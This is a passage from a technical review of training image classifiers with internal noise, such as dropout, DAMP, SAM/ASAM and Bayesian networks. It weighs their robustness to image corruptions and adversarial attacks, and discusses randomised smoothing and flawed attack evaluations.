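| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.754 | 0.034 | 0.043 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.416 | 0.723 | 0.136 | 0.071 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | – | 0.064 | – |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.299 | 0.667 | 0.037 | 0.032 |

Dropout improved calibration on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but improved the Brier score only on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet result may understate what dropout can do, because Ovadia and colleagues tuned each method's settings on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Using dropout only before the last layer helped very little on CIFAR-10, which fits Trinh and colleagues' decision to put noise in every layer.

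Ensembles had the best Brier scores on both datasets, although their members contain no internal noise. Each member is an ordinary network trained from a different random start, so it is roughly a MAP solution and is insensitive to directions absent from the training data. Doubling the number of filters in a single network made it no more accurate under medium or severe corruption, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' scores.

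### From a changed input to changed weights

In 2024 Trinh and colleagues dropped the learned noise distribution and the averaging at test time. Their method, Data Augmentation via Multiplicative Perturbations (DAMP), multiplies every weight by random noise during training, then uses the network without noise.

In the single-neuron formula given earlier, adding e to the input x has the same effect as multiplying the weights by ξ = 1 + e/x. But ξ depends on x, so the same corruption can require a different ξ for each image. Brightening by 0.1, for example, requires a multiplier of 1.2 for a pixel of 0.5 and 2 for a pixel of 0.1. DAMP applies the same multipliers to many images at once, so it matters whether one ξ can represent a corruption across a whole dataset.

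Noise inside the network can protect against some corruptions, at least when it is applied to a fully connected first layer. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so it multiplies the image x by a matrix A. Since w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x, multiplying each weight wᵢ by ξᵢ = (Aᵀw)ᵢ/wᵢ has the same effect as blurring, for every image, as long as no weight is zero. If blur replaces two pixels with their average, and their weights are 1 and 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and 3. DAMP would almost never draw a 3, because its multipliers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.25.

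For pixel noise there is generally no such ξ, because the noise differs from image to image and adjusting a neuron's 3,072 weights can't match 50,000 unrelated changes. The single-neuron formula therefore motivates DAMP but doesn't show that DAMP's noise imitates the benchmark corruptions.

### What the theorem establishes

Trinh and colleagues address the whole dataset in their Theorem 1. For a corruption g of bounded size, it states that there are multipliers ξ_g and a constant C_g > 0 with

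L(ω; g(S)) ≤ L(ω ⊙ ξ_g; S) + (C_g/2)‖ω‖²

where L is the average loss, S the clean training set and g(S) its corrupted version. The loss on corrupted images is thus at most the loss of a perturbed network on clean images, plus a term that looks like weight decay.

The proof first bounds the change in each image's loss by a linear term and a squared term. It then averages the linear terms over all images and layers, and looks for a change to the weights with the same linear effect on the average loss. For each weight, the required relative change is

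(1/H) × (sum over images of uₖ·δₖ) / (sum over images of uₖ·aₖ)

H is the number of layers, uₖ is the gradient of image k's loss at the neuron the weight leads to, aₖ is the activation the weight multiplies, and δₖ is the corruption's effect on that activation. With one layer and one image, this reduces to e/x. For a whole dataset, it matches only the average effect on the loss, and the effect on individual images may be quite different.

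The last step of the proof assumes that the loss is convex around the current weights, which Trinh and colleagues expect to hold at the end of training. But the denominator in the formula is, up to a constant, the gradient of the training loss with respect to that weight, and training drives this gradient towards zero. The required multipliers can therefore become very large towards the end of training, when the convexity assumption is most plausible.

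The theorem also requires the gradient with respect to the input to change smoothly, but in a rectifier network this gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Trinh and colleagues point out that the proof leaves out normalisation layers and attention, which the networks in their experiments use.

Even where the bound holds, it gives little support for DAMP. In the proof, C_g can depend on the current weights, and a large enough C_g satisfies the inequality for any multipliers. For DAMP to work as intended, random multipliers close to 1 would have to affect the loss in much the same way as real corruptions. The theorem doesn't show that they do, so the case for DAMP depends on its experiments.

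### The training algorithm

DAMP minimises the average loss over random multipliers, plus weight decay:

E over ξ ~ N(1, σ²I) of L(ω ⊙ ξ; S) + (λ/2)‖ω‖²

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and divide it into M equal parts.
2. For each part, draw a multiplier for every weight from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation σ.
3. Compute each part's gradient at its own perturbed weights.
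4. Average the M gradients and use the result to update the original weights.

In the experiments, M was 8, with one part for each graphics processor. Each image still passes through the network once, so a step takes about as long as in ordinary training.

As written, the algorithm only approximates the gradient of L(ω ⊙ ξ) with respect to ω, because step 3 leaves out a factor of ξ from the chain rule. If the loss is ω²/2, ω is 2 and ξ is 1.1, the algorithm uses a gradient of 2.2, but the exact value is 2.42. Leaving out the factor amounts to treating the change in the weights as fixed, as adversarial training does with its perturbations.

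### The worst-case version of the same noise

Replacing the average with a maximum gives

max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ρ of L(ω + ω ⊙ ξ; S)

where ξ is now the relative change in each weight. To first order, the loss rises by (ω ⊙ ∇L)·ξ, so the worst change is

ξ = ρ (ω ⊙ ∇L) / ‖ω ⊙ ∇L‖

Multiplying this by ω gives exactly the step that ASAM takes before it computes its gradient. Trinh and colleagues conclude that ASAM trains against worst-case multiplicative noise, except that it leaves out a second-derivative term to save computation.

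ASAM differs from SAM when weights have different sizes. For weights of 2 and 0.1, with gradients of 0.5 and 1 and ρ = 0.1, SAM changes the weights by 0.045 and 0.089, which almost doubles the smaller one. ASAM changes them by 0.199 and 0.001, or about 10% and 1%.

DAMP's random weight changes are much larger than ASAM's worst-case ones. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so relative changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 have an L2 norm of about 500, whereas ASAM used a radius of ρ = 1.5 for the same network. As with pixels, a small change to the weights in the worst direction can matter as much as a far larger random one.

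### Errors on corrupted images

Trinh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet three times with each method, for 90 epochs each time. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing contain cartoon-like and drawing-like versions of ImageNet pictures. The table gives errors in per cent.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Cartoon | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 23.6 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 49.6 | 77.4 |
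| DAMP | 23.8 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 71.1 |
| SAM | 23.2 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 47.6 | 74.8 |
| ASAM | 22.8 | 58.9 | 59.2 | 45.5 | 72.3 |

DAMP beats dropout on ImageNet-C by far more than the variation between runs, and better accuracy on clean images can't explain the gap. It beats ASAM by only 0.3 points, but it needed half the computation because SAM and ASAM compute two gradients per step.

DAMP also improves on dropout on ImageNet-C-bar, by 2.9 points compared with 3.1 on the original benchmark, whereas Patch Gaussian lost most of its gain on the new one. DAMP's gain therefore probably doesn't come from its noise resembling the original 15 corruptions. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, DAMP did slightly worse than dropout, with an error of 96.2% compared with 95.7%.

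DAMP's gain of three points is modest. Mintun and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the default way and got an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C, slightly lower than DAMP's 58.6%. Differences between training recipes can therefore change the error as much as DAMP does, so only comparisons within one set of experiments are informative. In the experiments of Rusak and colleagues, adding Gaussian noise to the images raised accuracy by about 10 points, or 5 when excluding the noise corruptions from the evaluation.

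Vision transformers benefited more. The next table shows single runs of ViT-S/16, a small transformer, with only basic data augmentation.

| Training of ViT-S/16 | Epochs | Hours | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100 | 20.6 | 28.55 | 65.87 | 64.52 |
| Dropout | 200 | 41.1 | 28.74 | 66.90 | 64.83 |
| DAMP | 100 | 20.7 | 25.50 | 57.85 | 57.02 |
| DAMP | 200 | 41.1 | 23.75 | 55.58 | 55.58 |
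| SAM | 100 | 41.0 | 23.91 | 55.56 | 55.93 |
| ASAM | 100 | 41.1 | 24.01 | 55.13 | 55.64 |

After 200 epochs, DAMP's error was 11 points lower than dropout's on ImageNet-C, but it was also 5 points lower on clean images. The dropout network got slightly worse with longer training while the DAMP network kept improving, so part of the gain probably comes from less overfitting. DAMP, SAM and ASAM were within half a point of one another on ImageNet-C when given equal training time, but DAMP was more than two points behind the other two when all three were trained for the same number of epochs.

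On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, ASAM had the lowest errors on clean and corrupted images. DAMP beat dropout at every severity and beat SAM in most cases. All methods ran for the same number of epochs, so ASAM used twice as much computation. An equal-time comparison might have narrowed its lead, as it did for the transformer.

Random and worst-case noise thus give similar results when applied to weights, but very different networks when applied to pixels. This fits the earlier point that both kinds of weight noise mainly penalise curvature near a minimum of the training loss. Because the noise here is multiplicative, the relevant curvature is that of DHD, where D is the diagonal matrix of the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

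### Why additive noise helps less

Trinh and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights instead of multiplying by it. At several noise levels, the resulting networks were only slightly more robust than networks trained without noise, and less robust than those trained with DAMP.

A likely reason is that a network can reduce the effect of additive noise by rescaling its weights. In a rectifier network without biases, multiplying all the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Noise of a fixed size then matters much less in the first layer and much more in the second, so training can shift the noise's effect to where it does least harm. Batch normalisation makes this easier still, because it cancels the scale of the layer before it. Goodfellow and colleagues met the same problem when they perturbed hidden activations, which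 grew until the perturbation no longer mattered. Rescaling doesn't help against multiplicative noise, because that noise grows with the weights.

### Does robustness transfer between corruptions?

DAMP depends on the assumption that resistance to simulated changes also protects against real ones. Trinh and colleagues tested a version of this assumption by training networks on one corruption at a time and measuring accuracy on the others. They corrupted half of the images in each batch.

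On CIFAR-100, training on zoom blur gave a better average over all corruptions than DAMP did, so some robustness transfers to other corruptions. But training on zoom blur reduced accuracy on clean and brightened images. The published comparison includes only the five training corruptions with the best averages, so transfer may be less reliable than it appears.

DAMP improved on ordinary training for every corruption type on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, without losing accuracy on clean images. The improvement includes fog and contrast, where Kireev and colleagues found that any amount of adversarial training reduces accuracy. DAMP's multiplicative weight noise may avoid this problem because its effect shrinks with the signal. Reducing an image's contrast to 30% of normal shrinks the differences between its pixels, but it also shrinks the disturbance that weight noise causes in them.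 Pixel noise of a fixed size would hide those differences, and a network trained on it learns to disregard small differences.

More recently, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues found much less transfer in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026). They added Gaussian noise to one hidden layer of a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They froze the weights up to that layer and retrained the later ones on clean images. In one version, the noise was independent and equally strong in every unit. In another, it had the same overall strength but followed the pattern of changes a particular corruption causes in the layer.

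Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 30% without noise, 29% with independent noise and 64% with noise shaped by motion blur. Independent noise gave some protection against Gaussian noise, impulse noise and snow, but little or none against the other corruptions. Noise shaped by one corruption mostly did not help against others. Shaping the noise also required knowing the test corruption in advance, which the rules of ImageNet-C forbid.

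These results are evidence against the idea that any internal noise protects against any corruption. They don't directly contradict the DAMP results, because Preble and colleagues used additive noise, confined it to one layer and left the earlier weights unchanged. DAMP multiplies every weight by noise and trains the whole network, so the early layers can adapt too.

Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest why noise in the deeper layers may matter. They recorded how much each feature of a ResNet-18 changes under a corruption, relative to the change in the image. The share of features that stayed nearly constant fell steadily with depth, for both fog and Gaussian noise. Disturbances grow as they pass through this ResNet, whereas Trinh and colleagues had put noise in every layer partly because they expected disturbances to fade. This growth is also a reason to train the deeper layers to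 tolerate disturbances.

Yang and colleagues used this finding in a training method that repeatedly selects the most stable filters and replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of them. For a ResNet-50, the method lowered mean corruption error from 76.7 to 72.4 on ImageNet-C, but only from 79.4 to 78.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. DAMP's gain was almost the same on both benchmarks, although its errors are on a different scale.

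Other researchers study weight noise as a problem in itself. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) examines networks that must keep working when their weights are noisy, as they are on analog chips, and treats this as a separate problem from corrupted inputs. A network could in principle tolerate noisy weights but not corrupted images, or the reverse, so testing it with noisy weights doesn't show how well it handles corrupted images.

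## Do networks trained with internal noise resist adversarial examples?

Training with internal noise gives a network very little protection against adversarial examples. If this training minimised the same loss as adversarial training, it should protect against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) about as well as adversarial training does. On ImageNet, random weight noise lowered a ResNet-50's error under FGSM by only 2.4 percentage points, to 88.3%. Later tests traced several reports of robust Bayesian neural networks to faulty attacks.

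### DAMP under a one-step attack

The 2022 paper on node-based networks reports no adversarial attacks, so the most direct evidence comes from DAMP, a later method that multiplies every weight by random noise during training. Trinh and colleagues attacked their ImageNet networks using FGSM with ε = 2/224 (about 0.009), slightly more than two intensity levels in an 8-bit image. The table gives the errors in per cent. The vision transformers all trained for about 41 hours, or 200 epochs for dropout and DAMP and 100 for SAM and ASAM.

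| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 90.7 | 90.95 |
| DAMP | 88.3 | 84.33 |
| SAM | 90.4 | 87.61 |
| ASAM | 89.7 | 85.85 |

For the ResNet-50, DAMP's gain over dropout under FGSM is not much smaller than its 3.1-point gain on ImageNet-C, but FGSM does far more damage than the corruptions do. It lowers the dropout network's accuracy by 67.1 points and the DAMP network's by 64.5, so DAMP prevents about 4% of the damage, compared with about 9% on ImageNet-C. Adversarial training has a much larger effect. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, it more than tripled a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack, although with a much smaller ε.

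DAMP lowered the transformer's error under attack by 6.6 points, but it also lowered the error on clean images by 5 points. After 100 epochs, DAMP's lead over dropout under attack was only 0.7 points. Data augmentation seems to matter more. Trinh and colleagues also trained the transformer for 500 epochs with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, and RandAugment, which alters images at random. The error under FGSM was then 62.45% with dropout and 59.87% with DAMP.

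These results are evidence against a shared training loss. SAM and ASAM train against worst-case changes, but to the weights rather than the inputs, and they did no better than DAMP. The small gains may also overstate the protection, because a network can resist FGSM, a single-step attack, and still fail completely under PGD.

### Why random noise leaves nearby errors in place

A random change has to be much larger than an adversarial one to reach the same decision boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that, for linear classifiers, the ratio of the two sizes is proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values. The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it. If that path has length r, a random change has only about 1/√d of its length along the path, so an image has to move about r√d to cross.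 The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to curved boundaries. The proof requires the boundary to be very flat, with a radius of curvature at least 15,000 times r for a single random direction and 3,072 input values. Fawzi and colleagues nevertheless found that the predicted distances were accurate for the deep networks they tested.

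They also considered an attacker who can search only a random m-dimensional subspace. Such an attacker needs a change of about r√(d/m). When m is 1% of d, that change is only ten times the smallest adversarial change, so even a little freedom to choose the direction is dangerous.

Ford and colleagues related the adversarial distance to the error rate under noise. If a linear classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies of an image wrong, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the distance to the boundary is

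r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of 5.5 in 3,072 dimensions, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

The formula also shows why training on random noise is an inefficient defence. At the same σ, moving the boundary to a distance of 0.5 requires the error rate to fall to about three in ten million, and moving it to a distance of 1 requires about 10⁻²³. Random draws almost never produce errors that rare, so the training loss barely penalises them.

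Real networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the linear prediction held fairly well for most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. In one example, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture, at σ = 0.08, as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the formula can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error if it uses the error rate for only one class.

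For noisy images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the boundary. The inequality doesn't cover the distance from the clean image, for which the formula is exact only if the boundary is flat.

Noise training and adversarial training both raised the noise level at which the error rate reached 1% and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on the noise level, and adversarial training on the distance. Ford and colleagues describe the gain in adversarial robustness from noise training as moderate, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had seen almost none on MNIST.

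Noise training can work well against very small attacks if there is enough data. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained networks on 66 million synthetic images to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. An attack with an L2 size of 0.15 cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. Training on pixel noise made the attack more than 90% less effective.

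This result is geometrically possible. With noise of σ = 0.08, an attack of 0.15 is less than two standard deviations long, and by the linear formula the boundary is farther away than that once the error rate under noise is below 3%. The usual CIFAR-10 attack of 8/255 has an L2 size of up to 1.74, and resisting an attack that large would require a far lower error rate or much stronger noise.

### The same cancellation inside the network

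DAMP applies its noise to the weights, but the effects on a unit's output still mostly cancel. For a linear unit with 3,072 inputs of 0.5 and weights of size 0.01, multiplying each weight by noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is equivalent to adding pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. This typically shifts the output by about 0.055. An FGSM step of 8/255 changes each pixel by only a third as much but shifts the output by 0.96. Training with this noise therefore makes the network tolerate shifts about 17 times smaller than the one the attack causes.

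The multipliers in a node-based network can act on whole units, so the matching changes to the image follow the units' gradients. But each unit gets its own random multiplier. If n units have similar effects on a class score, their random shifts add up to a total proportional to √n, while an attacker who can push all of them the same way gets a shift proportional to n. How closely a change to one image can achieve this depends on the network, so the gap between random and adversarial shifts may be smaller than it is for independent pixels.

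### Randomised smoothing

Noise can give provable protection if the classifier averages its predictions over noisy copies of the input. This method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and predicts the class that the underlying network chooses most often. Suppose that class has a probability p under the noise, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no change with an L2 size below

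R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the averaged prediction.

The proof relies on the fact that changing the image by δ shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies by δ, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap if δ is small compared with σ. If the predicted class had probability p before the change, its probability afterwards is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, a change of size 0.1 leaves the probability at about 91% or higher, and only a change of at least 0.23 can lower it to 50%.

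That is the same 0.23 as in the linear example, because a flat boundary is the worst case in the proof. But the two results apply to different classifiers. The linear formula estimates the distance to the original network's nearest error, while smoothing guarantees the prediction of the averaged classifier, even if the original network has errors much closer to the image.

Smoothing requires running the network on many noisy copies of each image, and the network has to be accurate on those noisy images. Because p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Feng and colleagues note that certified guarantees cover much smaller perturbations than the usual attacks use.

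Internal noise doesn't give the same guarantee. If Gaussian noise enters a hidden layer, the theorem applies to changes in that layer's activations. The earlier layers may turn a small change to the image into a large change in the activations. If they can amplify a change by a factor of 20, a radius of 0.23 in the activations guarantees a radius of only 0.012 in the image.

Multiplicative noise is worse in this respect. It leaves a unit with zero activation at zero in every draw. An attack that switches the unit on can therefore produce activations that no noisy version of the original image would produce, and the overlap argument fails. DAMP also turns its noise off after training, so there are no noise draws to average over.

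### The case for Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues proposed a different reason why averaging over weights might help. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that the input gradients of the sampled networks cancel under the posterior, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. Their theorem assumes unlimited training data and networks large enough to fit the data perfectly. The proof has three steps:

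1. Every sampled network has zero loss on the whole surface that contains the data. Its loss doesn't change along the surface, so any remaining gradient is perpendicular to it.
2. The data don't determine what happens away from the surface. For each network with a certain perpendicular gradient, there is another that agrees with it on all the data and has the opposite gradient.
3. If the prior doesn't favour either network, the posterior gives them equal weight and their gradients average to zero.

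For example, a pixel that is black in every training image can have a weight of 0.3 in one network and −0.3 in another, because the training data don't constrain that weight. Both networks respond to the pixel, but their gradients with respect to it average to zero. Izmailov and colleagues blamed such unconstrained weights for the poor performance of accurate Bayesian neural networks on noisy images.

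The first step, taken literally, makes the other two unnecessary. A smooth loss that can't be negative is at its minimum where it equals zero, so each network's gradient would be zero there without any averaging. The cancellation matters only for networks whose loss is small but not zero, and those don't quite meet the theorem's assumptions.

Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem requires the exact posterior, an uninformative prior and a limit that no real network reaches, and that there is no rigorous way to tell how close a network is to that limit. They also point out that FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so even a tiny average gradient can produce an effective attack. If the gradient is zero at the original image, PGD can still find a useful one after moving a short distance.

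In Carbone and colleagues' experiments, a Bayesian network sampled with HMC classified 96% of MNIST images correctly under FGSM and 97% under PGD, with ε = 0.1. Random changes of ±ε reduced accuracy to 85%. Random changes also did more damage than either attack in two of the other three comparisons. They took these results as confirmation that the gradients had vanished. But the worst change within the limit must be at least as harmful as a random one, so the attacks had failed to find it.

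Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) also reported a large advantage for Bayesian networks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*. But their adversarial examples came from an ordinary network, so the experiment measured how well those examples transfer to a Bayesian network, not how well it resists an attack designed for it.

### How a noisy gradient makes a network look robust

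Feng and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiments after correcting the attack code. The original figures also appear in a follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Bayesian network | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
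| Mean-field | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

They found three errors. First, the attack averaged the gradients of the individual losses, when it should have used the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. In a two-class problem, one sampled network might give the true class a probability of 0.9 and another might give it 0.001. The averaged gradient then puts ten times as much weight on the second network, which is already wrong, while the correct gradient puts 90 times as much weight on the first, which the attacker still has to fool.

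The second error was numerical. When the logits are very large, a computer rounds some probabilities to 0 or 1. The vector p − e_y in the gradient formula can then become exactly zero, so the attack doesn't move the image.

The third was a softmax applied twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23. It also shrinks the gradient when predictions are confident, which makes rounding errors more likely.

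Random noise can weaken an attack even when the code has none of these errors. Suppose every pixel has a true gradient of size 0.1, and one draw of the internal noise perturbs each gradient with a standard deviation of 1. Only 54% of the signs are then right, and under the linear approximation, an FGSM step based on this draw raises the loss by only 8% as much as a step with the correct signs. Averaging the gradient over 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, so 84% of the signs are right and the step achieves 68% of the full increase. The network is equally vulnerable in both cases, but it looks robust to an attacker who uses one draw.

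Feng and colleagues found this mistake in tests of another Bayesian network, which was trained with a penalty meant to improve robustness. The attack had used one randomly selected network. With the corrected attack, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell from 25.30% to 8.63% under FGSM and from 3.64% to 0.04% under PGD.

They then trained their own networks and attacked the averaged prediction, using 10 posterior samples for each step. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Function-space inference is a newer form of variational inference that works with the distribution of the network's outputs.

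| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.46 | 23.95 | 4.74 |
| Dropout kept on at test time | 94.12 | 26.45 | 4.23 |
| Mean-field | 94.75 | 37.17 | 5.25 |
| Function-space | 93.48 | 43.85 | 5.18 |

Function-space inference almost doubles the ordinary network's accuracy under FGSM, but under PGD all four networks fall below the 10% expected from guessing. DAMP's modest gains under FGSM could also disappear under PGD. HMC is too slow for a network of this size, but on MNIST, with ε = 0.3, a smaller HMC network scored 0.57% under PGD and an ordinary one 1.10%.

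A Bayesian network might still be useful if it were uncertain about adversarial examples and could refuse to classify them. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejecting the most uncertain images first and averaging accuracy over all rejection rates. Random rejection would score about 50%. On CIFAR-10, the networks scored about 20% under an attack that also reduced uncertainty, so they mostly rejected the clean images. The HMC network scored 60% on MNIST but 41% on Fashion-MNIST.

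Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments offered in support of Carbone and colleagues' theorem, but not the theorem itself. Ford and colleagues had suggested a simple check that could expose such problems: testing whether a defence also improves accuracy under Gaussian noise. A defence that moves errors further from the input should usually do so. They tested several earlier defences that had only made gradients uninformative, and none of them improved accuracy under this noise.

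### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly stopped relying on Bayesian averaging alone. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, designed attacks for Bayesian models in particular. One of them looks for an input x′ within a fixed distance of the original that minimises

‖μ(x′) − G*‖²

where μ(x′) is the model's average prediction and G* is any value the attacker wants it to give. Like the older feature-matching attacks, this closely resembles the search for an implicit corruption.

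The gradient is the product of two averages, the derivative of μ and the gap between μ(x′) and G*. Arce and colleagues estimate each from separate random draws, because using the same draws for both would bias the result.

Other researchers add adversarial examples directly to Bayesian training. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) does this for networks trained with variational inference. Its tests include Feng and colleagues' attack, which targets both accuracy and uncertainty. In *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, the posterior trained on the worst-case loss predicted clean data better than the ordinary posterior for some priors.

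The prior may also affect robustness. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a Gaussian prior gave the most unsafe predictions under FGSM on a small medical dataset. But the paper attacked each of 100 sampled networks separately and combined the outcomes, so it didn't measure how robust the averaged prediction is to the strongest attack.

The most favourable recent result for internal noise comes from Preble and colleagues, who also attacked their Fashion-MNIST networks with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at ε = 0.16. Accuracy was 0% without noise, 4% with independent noise and 33% with noise shaped by the attack. Under a one-step attack, the accuracies were 16%, 35% and 50%, respectively. If the attacks didn't average over the noise, the accuracies with noise are too high.

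Shaped noise transferred much better between attacks than it had between corruptions. Preble and colleagues got 33% accuracy under AutoPGD at ε = 0.18 with a pattern taken from images with ordinary Gaussian noise, compared with 25% for a pattern taken from AutoPGD itself. The pattern is therefore probably useful because it shows which directions in the layer respond most to small pixel changes, and finding those directions doesn't require an attack. Adversarial training still worked better, reaching 74% accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.1, compared with 57% for shaped noise.
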